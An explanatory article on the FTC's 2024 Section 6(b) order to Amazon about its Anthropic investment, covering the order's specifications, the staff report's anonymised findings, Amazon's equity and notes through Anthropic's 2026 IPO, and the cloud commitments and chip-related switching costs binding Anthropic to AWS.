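# The FTC's 2024 order to Amazon about its investment in Anthropic

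## The investment, the order and what Amazon had to hand over

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered Amazon to hand over documents about its investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Amazon had agreed four months earlier to invest up to $4 billion. The FTC sent parallel orders to Anthropic, Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. FTC staff used the answers in their report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

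The FTC ordered Amazon to hand over its contracts with Anthropic, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, is its main supplier of computing power, sells its models and develops rival ones. Outsiders knew little about the terms connecting these roles beyond what the two companies had announced.

### The deal of September 2023

Amazon and Anthropic announced their agreement on 25 September 2023. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* describes a minority stake for Amazon and a broader set of commercial arrangements. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". Anthropic would train and run models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, alongside the hardware it already used, and would help Amazon develop later versions of those chips.

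According to the joint press release, excerpted by the industry site Gilbane (2023), Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS. It also made a long-term promise to offer future generations of its models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using AI models from several developers. Amazon's own engineers could also use Bedrock to build Claude into Amazon products.

Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, but not its only one. Earlier in 2023, Google had invested $300 million for a reported 10% of Anthropic and had become its "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*). In October 2023, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Anthropic therefore had two investors that also rented it computers, and the FTC later studied both relationships.

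Anthropic wrote that its corporate governance was unchanged and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, would continue to guide it. Neither company disclosed the size of Amazon's stake.

The $4 billion was a ceiling, and most of it came later. Amazon first paid $1.25 billion for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. It also held a right to buy a second note for $2.75 billion, which would lapse at the end of March 2024, according to the Amazon filing described in CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024). Amazon announced on 27 March 2024 that it had made the second payment. So when the FTC's order went out in January, less than a third of the money had moved, and Amazon paid the rest while the study was under way. A 6(b) order does not freeze a deal. (Amazon committed another $4 billion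 that November.)

### Clouds, models and chips

A cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet. The three in this study are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which FTC staff call "CSPs", short for cloud service providers. An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, here Anthropic or OpenAI. Training sets a model's billions of internal numbers by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. Similar chips then run the finished model each time it answers a user. This is called inference, and each answer takes much less computing than training.

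Ordinary processors are badly suited to this because it takes an enormous number of parallel calculations. Developers use graphics processors (GPUs) from firms such as Nvidia, or chips that the cloud providers design themselves. Anyone with the money can buy a GPU, but customers can only rent time on Amazon's Trainium chips, through AWS. Software written for one make of chip may not run on another.

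An AI developer would want an investor with data centres because training models is so expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A cloud provider can supply both the cash and the machines. It can also supply customers, since a business that already uses AWS can reach Claude through Bedrock without training a model or signing up with Anthropic separately. Amazon also offers its own models on Bedrock, which at the time were a series called Titan.

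### How a 6(b) order works

The FTC issued the order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act of 1914. That section, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, lets the FTC require a company to file special reports, or written answers to specific questions, about its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. The agency may demand those answers under oath.

A recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the order, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it (FTC, 2025). A company that still has not complied thirty days after a notice owes a penalty for each day of default. The statute sets the penalty at $100 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $680 by 2024, according to the Federal Register. That amount is negligible for Amazon, but a court order would be more serious, and so is the criminal provision in the U.S. Code. Under that provision, anyone who wilfully makes a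 false statement in a required report risks a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both.

The FTC does not need to suspect a violation before it sends a 6(b) order. When it investigates possible breaches of the law, it typically uses a civil investigative demand to obtain documents and testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024) called the January orders "subpoenas", which is fair in that the companies had to comply, but the word suggests a case against somebody, and there was none. A 6(b) study normally ends in a report, whereas in a lawsuit the FTC would have to allege a breach of the law and ask for a remedy.

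This was not a merger review either. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before they close certain large acquisitions, so that officials can examine the deals in advance. Lent, Martino and colleagues (2024) observed in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Partnerships, Signaling Intensified Focus on Emerging Tech*, a note for the law firm Skadden, that the structure of these investments exempted the companies from reporting them. The FTC therefore did not receive the paperwork it would usually have seen through that process. It had looked at unreported deals before, publishing a study in 2021 of 616 acquisitions that Amazon and four other technology companies had made without having to report them.

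A 6(b) study is not completely separate from enforcement. When the FTC announced the orders on 25 January 2024, it noted that findings from such studies can inform its later actions. A company answering a 6(b) order therefore has good reason to assume that an enforcement lawyer might later read its answer.

The commissioners had voted 3-0 to send the orders. Each company had 45 days from receipt to respond, which gave Amazon until roughly 10 March. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the study would examine whether deals by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". The agency also said it wanted to understand the relationships better. Staff later explained that they had picked the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships because press coverage showed these were the largest. They added that public information had left gaps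 about the partnerships' terms and possible effect on the market.

### The five specifications

Appendix A of the staff report contains the FTC's questions, called specifications, as a template with a blank for the name of each company's partner. Amazon's partner was Anthropic.

Specification 1 required Amazon to provide every agreement for its investment in or partnership with Anthropic, together with term sheets, schedules, attachments and side letters (separate documents that add to or alter a main contract). This includes the convertible notes and, on any natural reading, the cloud, chip and Bedrock arrangements announced with them. Amazon also had to identify and explain each strategic rationale that the company, or any of its officers, directors or employees, had discussed or contemplated, so an official statement of purpose would not have been enough if executives had discussed other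 reasons among themselves.

Specification 2 covers Amazon's influence over Anthropic. The FTC asked for explanations and for documents "sufficient to show" them, a lighter demand than "all documents". Amazon had to describe its part in Anthropic's decisions about launching, developing and dropping products, setting prices, granting access, and hiring and allocating staff. It also had to list the subjects, participants and dates of regular meetings, and disclose any governance or oversight rights, such as board seats, including rights it "may exercise". The words "may exercise" matter because a minority investor can hold a contractual option that never shows in day-to-day dealings. Anthropic's public assurance that its governance was unchanged did not settle whether Amazon held such an option.

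Specification 3 required Amazon to give the FTC the analyses, reports, studies and surveys that its senior managers had used to judge how the deal would affect competition, other companies, Amazon's market position and its plans to invest, expand or cut back. This included work by outside advisers. If an Amazon executive had commissioned a paper on whether backing Anthropic made spending on Titan less worthwhile, Amazon had to include it.

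Specification 4 is the broadest, and the FTC's press release undersold it as "competition for AI inputs and resources". It covers all documents prepared by or for senior management since 1 January 2022, almost 21 months before the deal, on six matters:

- any agreement or expectation of exclusivity between Amazon and Anthropic, in any line of business;
- privileged access for either company to the other's products or services;
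- restrictions on Anthropic's freedom to set prices and terms, grant access to its products or make other business decisions;
- competitive conditions in cloud computing and generative AI, including chips, training data and models;
- the use of cloud computing in generative AI products;
- Amazon's willingness or ability to supply cloud or AI services to other companies, with any discussion of prices, shortages or contractual limits.

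The last item extends the inquiry beyond the partnership. If a rival of Anthropic that wanted scarce chips from AWS appeared anywhere in the study, it would be in these documents. The word "expectation" in the first two items covers understandings that never became part of a signed contract.

Specification 5 asked for whatever Amazon had already given to any other government body, including foreign ones, in an inquiry on the same subjects. In January 2024, Amazon may have had little about Anthropic to hand over under this specification, because the French competition authority did not open its inquiry into such investments until February, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did not begin investigating the Amazon–Anthropic partnership until August.

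### From the answers to the report

The five companies continued to supply information after the 45-day deadline, until September 2024, and staff added public material up to January 2025. The commissioners voted 5-0 to let staff issue the report, and three of them issued separate statements. The FTC published the report on 17 January 2025.

The report's table of investments lists $8 billion for Amazon, including the money announced in November 2024. The confidential evidence stops two months before that announcement, so staff knew of the later investment from public announcements, and what they learned from Amazon's files covers the partnership before it.

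### Reading the anonymised findings

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act forbids the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. In the cover letter to each company, the FTC (2024) promised to report such information only "on an aggregate or anonymous basis", and to give ten days' notice, with some statutory exceptions, before disclosing anything marked confidential. The promise gave the companies less reason to fight the orders, but it also meant that the report's most revealing passages don't name the companies they describe.

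Staff referred to "one CSP", "at least one partnership" or "multiple partnerships", and blacked out names, figures and sometimes whole sentences. Where they named Amazon, the information generally came from a press release, a news story or a company statement.

A finding about "one CSP" may therefore describe Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and is not evidence about Amazon in particular. Context may not identify the company either. One cloud provider wrote that working closely with its partner would strengthen "our silicon". This could refer to Amazon's Trainium chips, but Google and Microsoft also design AI chips. Staff also found that at least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, and that at least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. These findings don't establish that Amazon's engineers worked inside Anthropic or that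 Amazon trained its Titan models on Claude's output.

The phrase "multiple partnerships" supports a slightly stronger inference. There were only three partnerships, and Anthropic was the developer in two, so a term found in two or more must appear in at least one of Anthropic's deals, though that could be its deal with Google rather than Amazon.

The report's summary lists terms that "the partnerships" contain, as if all three shared them, but a footnote says that a given term may not apply to every partnership. The FTC's press release repeated the list without the footnote, so someone who read only the release could easily assume that Amazon had every right on it.

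The report gives the views of FTC staff, which are not necessarily the Commission's, and does not assess whether anyone acted illegally. Staff described it as neither a formal legal nor a formal economic analysis. They used "market" in the everyday sense, without defining one for antitrust purposes, and cautioned against extending the findings to other partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. They wrote that judging the effect on competition would require facts from other market participants. The study's confidential evidence came from the five companies that had signed the deals.

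## Equity, revenue sharing and influence over Anthropic

By 30 June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, more than four times the $4 billion maximum of the 2023 deal. Amazon broke down the total in its quarterly report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025 it spent $8 billion on convertible notes, which covers the original deal and the further $4 billion of November 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock, half in the Series G funding round and half in Series H.

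Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, alongside a new cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Most of that appears to be a financing facility, under which Amazon has committed to provide up to $20 billion on agreed conditions. After the Series H purchase, $15 billion of the facility remained available.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts that Anthropic filed with its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. The timing of Amazon's investment depends on milestones, and Anthropic redacted the capacity units behind them, so outsiders can see how much Amazon still has to invest but not exactly what has to happen before Anthropic gets the money.

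### From a loan to shares

Until Amazon converted its notes, it was a lender. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would normally be repaid before shareholders from whatever was left. If Anthropic did well, Amazon could convert the notes into shares at a price set in the contract. Amazon's early notes convert at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. At the lower conversion price, $1 million of notes becomes roughly 478,000 shares, worth almost $40 million at the IPO price.

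While Anthropic was still a private company, Amazon converted some of its notes into nonvoting preferred stock. This meant giving up the right to repayment in exchange for owning part of the company. Preferred shareholders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, in an April 2026 filing, valued its preferred stock at $32 billion and its remaining notes at $42.2 billion. Amazon didn't buy preferred stock for cash until the second quarter, so the $32 billion must have come from converted notes.

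Since the IPO, all of Amazon's shares have been Class N common stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N has the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except in voting and conversion. Class N carries no vote unless the law requires one. If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

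### What FTC staff found about ownership

FTC staff concluded in January 2025 that the partnerships gave cloud providers "significant equity", but their discussion of the finding includes no percentages. They cited press reports that Amazon and Google held nonvoting shares in Anthropic. They knew of no public disclosure about what kind of ownership Microsoft had in OpenAI, although press reports said the profit Microsoft could receive was capped at $92 billion. Staff added that a cloud provider might benefit if its partner became more valuable.

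FTC staff had stronger evidence on full acquisitions, but redacted much of it. At least some of the five companies recognised that a cloud provider might acquire its AI developer. Staff quoted one company's internal writing on the subject but redacted the quotation. Other documents indicated that some companies were less receptive to the idea. Staff did not identify the companies in either group, or say whether the less receptive ones were cloud providers or developers.

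In their summary, staff wrote that the partnerships "leave open the possibility" of a full acquisition. That is true of any contract that doesn't forbid a takeover. Mentioning an acquisition in a memo doesn't give a company the option to make one, and the published findings don't establish that Amazon had such an option or wanted one. The companies had also considered further funding, which Amazon later provided.

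### The 12% cap

Amazon can convert its Anthropic notes only while its stake in the company stays at or below 12%. Rijo's summary of the S-1 exhibits describes this as a cap on Amazon's stake, while INDmoney, an investment site, describes it as a limit on the notes. It is not a general limit on how much of Anthropic Amazon may own. Amazon held 14.6% after the IPO, according to the final prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

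The two percentages may also use different share counts. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are a 14.6% stake, Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares. But Fortune's $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price implies about 18 billion, presumably because it includes notes, employee options and other claims that could become shares. On that larger count, Amazon has less than 11%. Anthropic's contract with Amazon may use a count closer to the larger one, which would explain how Amazon could convert some notes at the IPO and still own more than 12% on the prospectus measure.

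Lichtenberg reported that Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the IPO. The cap gives Anthropic little protection from Amazon, because Amazon can waive it. Investors often ask for such caps to stay below ownership levels that trigger heavier accounting or disclosure duties, and Amazon may have had a similar reason. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic.

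### What the stake is worth

Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the IPO price on 19 November 2026, the day trading began. Anthropic closed the offering at that price the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The unconverted notes would add about $128 billion if Amazon could convert all of them into shares.

| Date | What the figure includes | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 filing | $32bn of preferred stock and $42.2bn of notes | $74.2bn | Fortune |
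| 30 June 2026 | $92.5bn of preferred stock and $97.9bn of notes | $190.4bn | INDmoney |
| 19 November 2026 | Shares only, at $83 each | $161bn | Lichtenberg |
| 19 November 2026 | Shares, plus all notes as if converted | About $289bn | Lichtenberg |

The apparent fall between June and November comes from leaving out the notes. Pre-IPO claims that Amazon owned nearly a fifth of Anthropic came from dividing the June value by the company's $965 billion valuation at the time, which gives 19.7%. INDmoney called this calculation a sensible shortcut but warned that it is not a count of shares.

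The notes are an asset in Amazon's accounts and a debt in Anthropic's. Anthropic may have to settle the debt in shares, so the debt grows as the shares gain value. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. It attributed $72.4 billion of the loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes. The revaluation used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the loss reflected Anthropic's rising stock and that the notes were "already de facto converted". That overstates the case for Amazon, which kept a large block of notes unconverted through the IPO.

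Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income, primarily from Anthropic, in *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, its earnings release for the second quarter of 2026. Almost all of this came from marking up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion to match the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds, according to a passage of Amazon's quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The profit therefore did not mirror Anthropic's loss. Adding the markup and $10 billion of new purchases to $32 billion gives the $92.5 billion Amazon reported in June.

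Over the same quarter, the value of Amazon's notes rose by almost $56 billion. Amazon's other income was only about $3 billion, so it must have kept most of the gain out of its profit. US accounting rules allow this for some debt investments. Anthropic included the revaluation of its notes in its loss. But a company doesn't normally record a loss when its own preferred stock rises in value, so Amazon's $50.5 billion gain would have no matching entry in Anthropic's results.

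The companies could also value the same note differently, because the notes had no market price before the IPO and each company had to estimate one. According to INDmoney, Amazon adjusted its values for the securities' rights and for expected events that would let it sell. A holder that cannot convert past a 12% cap might reasonably value a note at less than the shares it could convert into. Anthropic's $72.4 billion figure can't be compared directly with Amazon's valuation of its notes, however, because it also covers derivatives and instruments held by other investors.

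### Revenue sharing

A cloud provider can also take a share of its partner's revenue. FTC staff cited press reports that all three partnerships had revenue-sharing agreements, including for sales through the AI developer's own API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Internal documents confirmed that multiple partnerships shared revenue "in various ways", but staff blacked out the examples. Because two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, at least one of them must have shared revenue. The visible text doesn't confirm that any cloud provider received part of a developer's direct API sales.

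When a business buys Claude through Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and handles the customer's account, and a fee for that work is ordinary commerce. If Amazon also took a share of Anthropic's direct sales, Anthropic could not avoid the charge by finding its own customers.

Anthropic confirmed in its 2026 filings that cloud marketplaces charge it the ordinary kind of fee. The marketplaces bill customers, collect the payments and send Anthropic the proceeds minus their fees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Sales through these marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026 and 44% for the first nine months, so it must have been below 44% in the third quarter.

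These percentages combine Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they show how much revenue came through the marketplaces, not how much the cloud providers kept. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales in that period were about $7.8 billion. If the fees relate to the same sales, the three providers together kept at least a third, but this rough estimate does not give Amazon's rate.

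### Consultation and board seats

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the AI developer. One gave the provider input on matters that staff redacted, and at least one entitled it to advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice is weaker than a right of consent, but it lets a provider object while a decision can still be changed, or adjust its own plans. Staff cautioned that the companies had used these rights to different extents, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

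Staff gave examples of board ties only for Microsoft and OpenAI, not for Amazon. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, although OpenAI planned to keep sharing information through regular meetings. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

### The parity clause

Some agreements gave the cloud provider exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required the developer to treat the provider as well as it treated other clouds or its own service. At least two of the partnerships, and therefore at least one of Anthropic's, restricted how the developer could share the partnership's benefits with other companies.

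One cloud provider listed the kinds of parity it had sought. Its "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as another party, whose name FTC staff redacted. It also wanted equal features, support, terms of service, regional availability, prices, marketing and pay for the developer's salespeople. Sales pay matters because salespeople who earn more on direct sales have a reason to steer customers away from the cloud. The provider may not have obtained everything it sought.

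At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API. If a new model were ready for the developer's API on 1 March but not for the partner's cloud until 15 March, the developer would have to wait, losing two weeks in which it could have been the only seller and given customers a reason to sign up directly. The clause also barred the developer from reserving a substantially better model for direct customers.

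A cloud provider with such a clause can affect a launch date without casting a vote. The developer can launch once the cloud is ready, so the clause isn't a full veto, but a slow partner could still delay the launch. FTC staff did not name the partnership, which could be Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. Anthropic's public promise to offer future models through Bedrock doesn't show that it is Amazon's, because Anthropic could keep that promise and still release the models elsewhere first.

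### Whether Amazon needs a vote

Under the arrangements described in Anthropic's S-1, Amazon has little formal power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. On other matters put to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors, a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. The founders' company could outvote Amazon even if Amazon's shares carried votes, so Amazon lost little power by giving those votes up. Amazon also could not take control by buying Anthropic's shares on the stock market.

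Any right to be consulted or notified would more likely be in a contract. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement and financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google, and it blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. Securities rules let a company omit terms only if it treats them as confidential and they are not material. A veto over Anthropic's major decisions would be hard to call immaterial, so the redactions are unlikely to hide one, though they could more easily hide a right to advance notice.

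Amazon has leverage even without any such right. It is due to invest another $15 billion if Anthropic meets the conditions, and it runs one of the marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic told investors that these marketplaces give the cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It described the conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't evidence that Amazon has forced a decision on Anthropic. FTC staff gave no example of that in their findings on control.

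Amazon also has reasons for restraint, because harming Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and Anthropic can sell through Google and Microsoft. Amazon can probably make some decisions expensive for Anthropic, and how expensive depends largely on how easily Anthropic could move its computing elsewhere.

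## Cloud spending commitments and the cost of switching

Anthropic's September 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports that FTC staff cited. This was the same as the maximum Amazon had agreed to invest. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Staff could give no public figure more precise than "billions" for what OpenAI had promised to spend with Microsoft.

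FTC staff called this circular spending because a cloud provider's investment comes back to it as payment for its services. Anthropic could meet the commitment with cash from any source, and could spend it on training models, running them for customers or storing data. Amazon's second $4 billion investment, in November 2024, may have come with a further spending commitment, which the staff report's total for Amazon does not include.

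### What Amazon has at risk

If Amazon invests $4 billion and Anthropic spends $4 billion on AWS, Amazon still has to pay for the chips, buildings, electricity and staff behind the service. This example assumes that each dollar of cloud service costs Amazon 60 cents to deliver, though the real figure is not public.

| Step | Cash flow | Amazon's running total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests in Anthropic | −$4.0bn | −$4.0bn |
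| Amazon pays to deliver the cloud service | −$2.4bn | −$6.4bn |
| Anthropic pays its AWS bills | +$4.0bn | −$2.4bn |

Amazon's net outlay is $2.4 billion, and it still holds its entire $4 billion investment. If Anthropic then failed and the investment became worthless, Amazon would lose $2.4 billion in cash instead of $4 billion. The net outlay depends heavily on the assumed cost. It is $1.6 billion at 40 cents per dollar and $3.2 billion at 80 cents.

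Amazon has to build a data centre before Anthropic can rent it, so in this example Amazon could have as much as $6.4 billion at risk before Anthropic starts paying. In internal documents, one unnamed cloud provider judged the downside limited because it could rent the equipment to someone else or use it internally if its partner defaulted.

Circular spending protects an investor only if it brings in business that the investor would not otherwise have had. If Amazon could have sold the same computing time to other customers for $4 billion, Anthropic's spending does not reduce Amazon's potential loss, and the full $4 billion investment is at risk. This is a realistic possibility because AI chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024. FTC staff were suitably cautious, writing that cloud providers "may have potentially aimed" to reduce their losses through such spending.

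Discounts also reduce what Amazon recovers, because a discounted service costs just as much to deliver. Cloud providers routinely charge less to customers who commit in advance. Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment, while an industry guide described 6% as reasonable for a customer committing $1 million a year to AWS. FTC staff found that some discounts for AI partners were much larger than certain advertised ones. They had not asked what other big customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners got special treatment or the usual bulk discount.

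### One deal or two

At least one company that received an order had claimed publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, explaining that one team had decided to invest and another had negotiated the spending commitment. FTC staff contrasted this claim with internal documents suggesting that multiple companies saw the two as linked. One cloud provider's list of strategic reasons for a partnership began with a large opportunity to secure committed spending.

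Both accounts can be true, because two teams can negotiate separately and still report to an executive who approves neither deal without the other. Using separate teams is a way of organising work, and is little evidence of whether a company would have invested without the cloud contract. Staff did not name the company in either case.

The evidence about Amazon from 2026 is better. In April, Amazon used a single statement to announce its new investment and Anthropic's promise to spend over $100 billion on AWS in ten years. The contracts filed with Anthropic's S-1 tie the timing of Amazon's investment to milestones that involve computing capacity, which makes it hard to treat the funding and the cloud service as unrelated. The joint announcement alone would not establish that link, because it could describe two independent contracts.

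The word "circular" fits the 2026 deal less well. In 2023, Amazon's investment could cover Anthropic's whole spending commitment. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion under the new deal, that would cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic later disclosed. Anthropic will have to get most of the money for AWS from customers, lenders or other investors.

### Contracts that make leaving expensive

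FTC staff were concerned that these agreements could turn AI developers into long-term customers of their investors. The staff divided the cost of switching into contractual and technical parts.

A spending commitment is the most direct contractual cost of switching clouds. Suppose a training job costs $100 million on AWS and $80 million on a rival cloud. A customer with no commitment saves $20 million by moving. But if moving the job would leave a customer $100 million short of its AWS minimum, and it must pay any shortfall, it owes Amazon the $100 million anyway and moving costs it an extra $80 million. The rival would have to do the job for free to match AWS. Once the customer has met its minimum, the two clouds compete on price as usual.

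Exclusivity goes further, because it stops a developer from using another cloud even when it is willing to pay for both. The staff report's public example is Microsoft, which OpenAI named its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. The two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Anthropic's public terms with Amazon instead made AWS its "primary" cloud provider from 2023 and, from November 2024, also its "primary training partner". "Primary" implies that AWS would get most of the work but not necessarily all of it, and Anthropic was also using Google's cloud.

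Staff also said a developer might have to stay with a cloud provider to get more investment from it. This was a plausible worry for Anthropic in 2024, because Amazon's second investment and the new training role came in the same announcement. The worry is much weaker since the IPO, in which Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion before fees. The $15 billion that Amazon may still invest is useful, but Anthropic can raise far more elsewhere.

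Cloud providers charge customers egress fees to move data out of their clouds. People who responded to a 2023 FTC inquiry complained about these fees, and FTC staff suggested that AI developers might have to take them into account. Staff gave no amounts, and the fees are probably a minor issue for a company of Anthropic's size. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, moving 100 million gigabytes would cost $5 million.

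The package as a whole may matter more than any single term. A developer that needs both cash and computing power might accept a longer commitment than it would if it were buying only computing power. FTC staff did not know whether the developers could have obtained both without the other conditions. Anthropic's AWS commitment grew from five years in the 2023 contract to ten in the 2026 contract, but by then Anthropic had more suppliers and investors to choose from, so the longer commitment doesn't show that Amazon forced it.

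### Trainium and Neuron

Amazon does not sell its Trainium chips, so a developer that leaves AWS loses access to them and has to replace some of its software. Amazon's Neuron programming tools, which translate a model's calculations into instructions for Trainium and Inferentia chips, did not work with any other chips when FTC staff wrote their report. The developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to another cloud, but engineers would have to rewrite the code that deals directly with the chip, then check that the model still ran correctly and fast enough.

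Nvidia's software, CUDA, is just as closely tied to Nvidia's chips, but many cloud providers offer those chips. Unlike developers using Trainium, those using Nvidia chips can therefore change clouds without changing chips.

FTC staff cited OpenAI as evidence of how long a move to another cloud provider can take. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and a December 2020 change to its public code was labeled "move to azure". Staff inferred that OpenAI was still migrating 17 months after the deal. This evidence is weak because the change was to the code for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and OpenAI may have moved its important systems long before it updated that code.

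Helping to design Amazon's Trainium chips could make it harder for Anthropic to stop using them. Anthropic works on future versions with Annapurna Labs, the chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $370 million. Anthropic's engineers can point out what slows their models down, and Amazon can change the next chip to address it. The better the chip suits Claude, the more performance Anthropic gives up by switching to another. If Anthropic left, Amazon would also be left with a chip built around a former customer's needs.

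Cloud providers had their own reasons for wanting co-design. At least one participant estimated that it had improved the performance providers got for their money. At least one provider, which staff did not name, saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major AI developer was not training only on a competitor's chips.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. Its new agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy capacity on later generations. The agreement also secures up to five gigawatts of new capacity, measured by the electrical power the data centres can draw. Even if its software ran perfectly on other chips, Anthropic would need to find a comparable number of them to rent.

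### Three clouds in 2026

Anthropic disclosed the minimum amounts of its cloud commitments in its S-1, replacing earlier press estimates. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) took the following figures from the version filed on 2 November. EconoTimes had reported the same Amazon minimum from the October filing. The yearly averages assume even spending over each contract, which the contracts may not require.

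| Cloud provider | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | Share of total minimum | Share of yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5bn | 44% | 48% |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0bn | 40% | 32% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7bn | 16% | 20% |

Amazon's share is smaller when measured per year because its contract lasts the longest. The new minimum of $11 billion a year is still almost 14 times the yearly average under the 2023 contract.

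Google's share is probably larger than the table shows. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, but left this out of its table of obligations. Including it would cut Amazon's share of the total to 26% or 27%. The Decoder had earlier reported a $200 billion commitment to Google over five years, well above the $121.3 billion minimum. The two figures may cover different things, so the press figures from 2023 also warrant some caution.

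Anthropic also has suppliers other than the three big clouds. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's total cloud commitments at at least $475 billion, including deals with SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. The minimum commitment to Amazon is about 23% of that.

These numbers weaken the claim that Anthropic is tied to Amazon. Anthropic has large contracts for both Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so its engineers have to support two kinds of chip with different software. It can therefore move some work between Amazon and Google without rewriting all its software. It also sells Claude through all three big clouds, so a business customer does not need an AWS account to use it.

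Anthropic's use of more than one cloud is not enough to dismiss the FTC staff's concern, because staff knew when they studied the company that it already used both Amazon and Google. Its contract with Microsoft is more informative. Anthropic signed that contract in November 2025, according to Sean, so it was able to add a third large cloud while its earlier commitment to AWS was still running.

Adding a supplier is easier than dropping one, especially for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The company could give Microsoft new work without taking any away from Amazon, but it has not yet shown that it could move a large part of its existing work off AWS.

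### Paying whether or not it uses the capacity

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google each contain a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic used $90 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion for services it had not used. According to Sean, Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Its Microsoft contract is a little more flexible because Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

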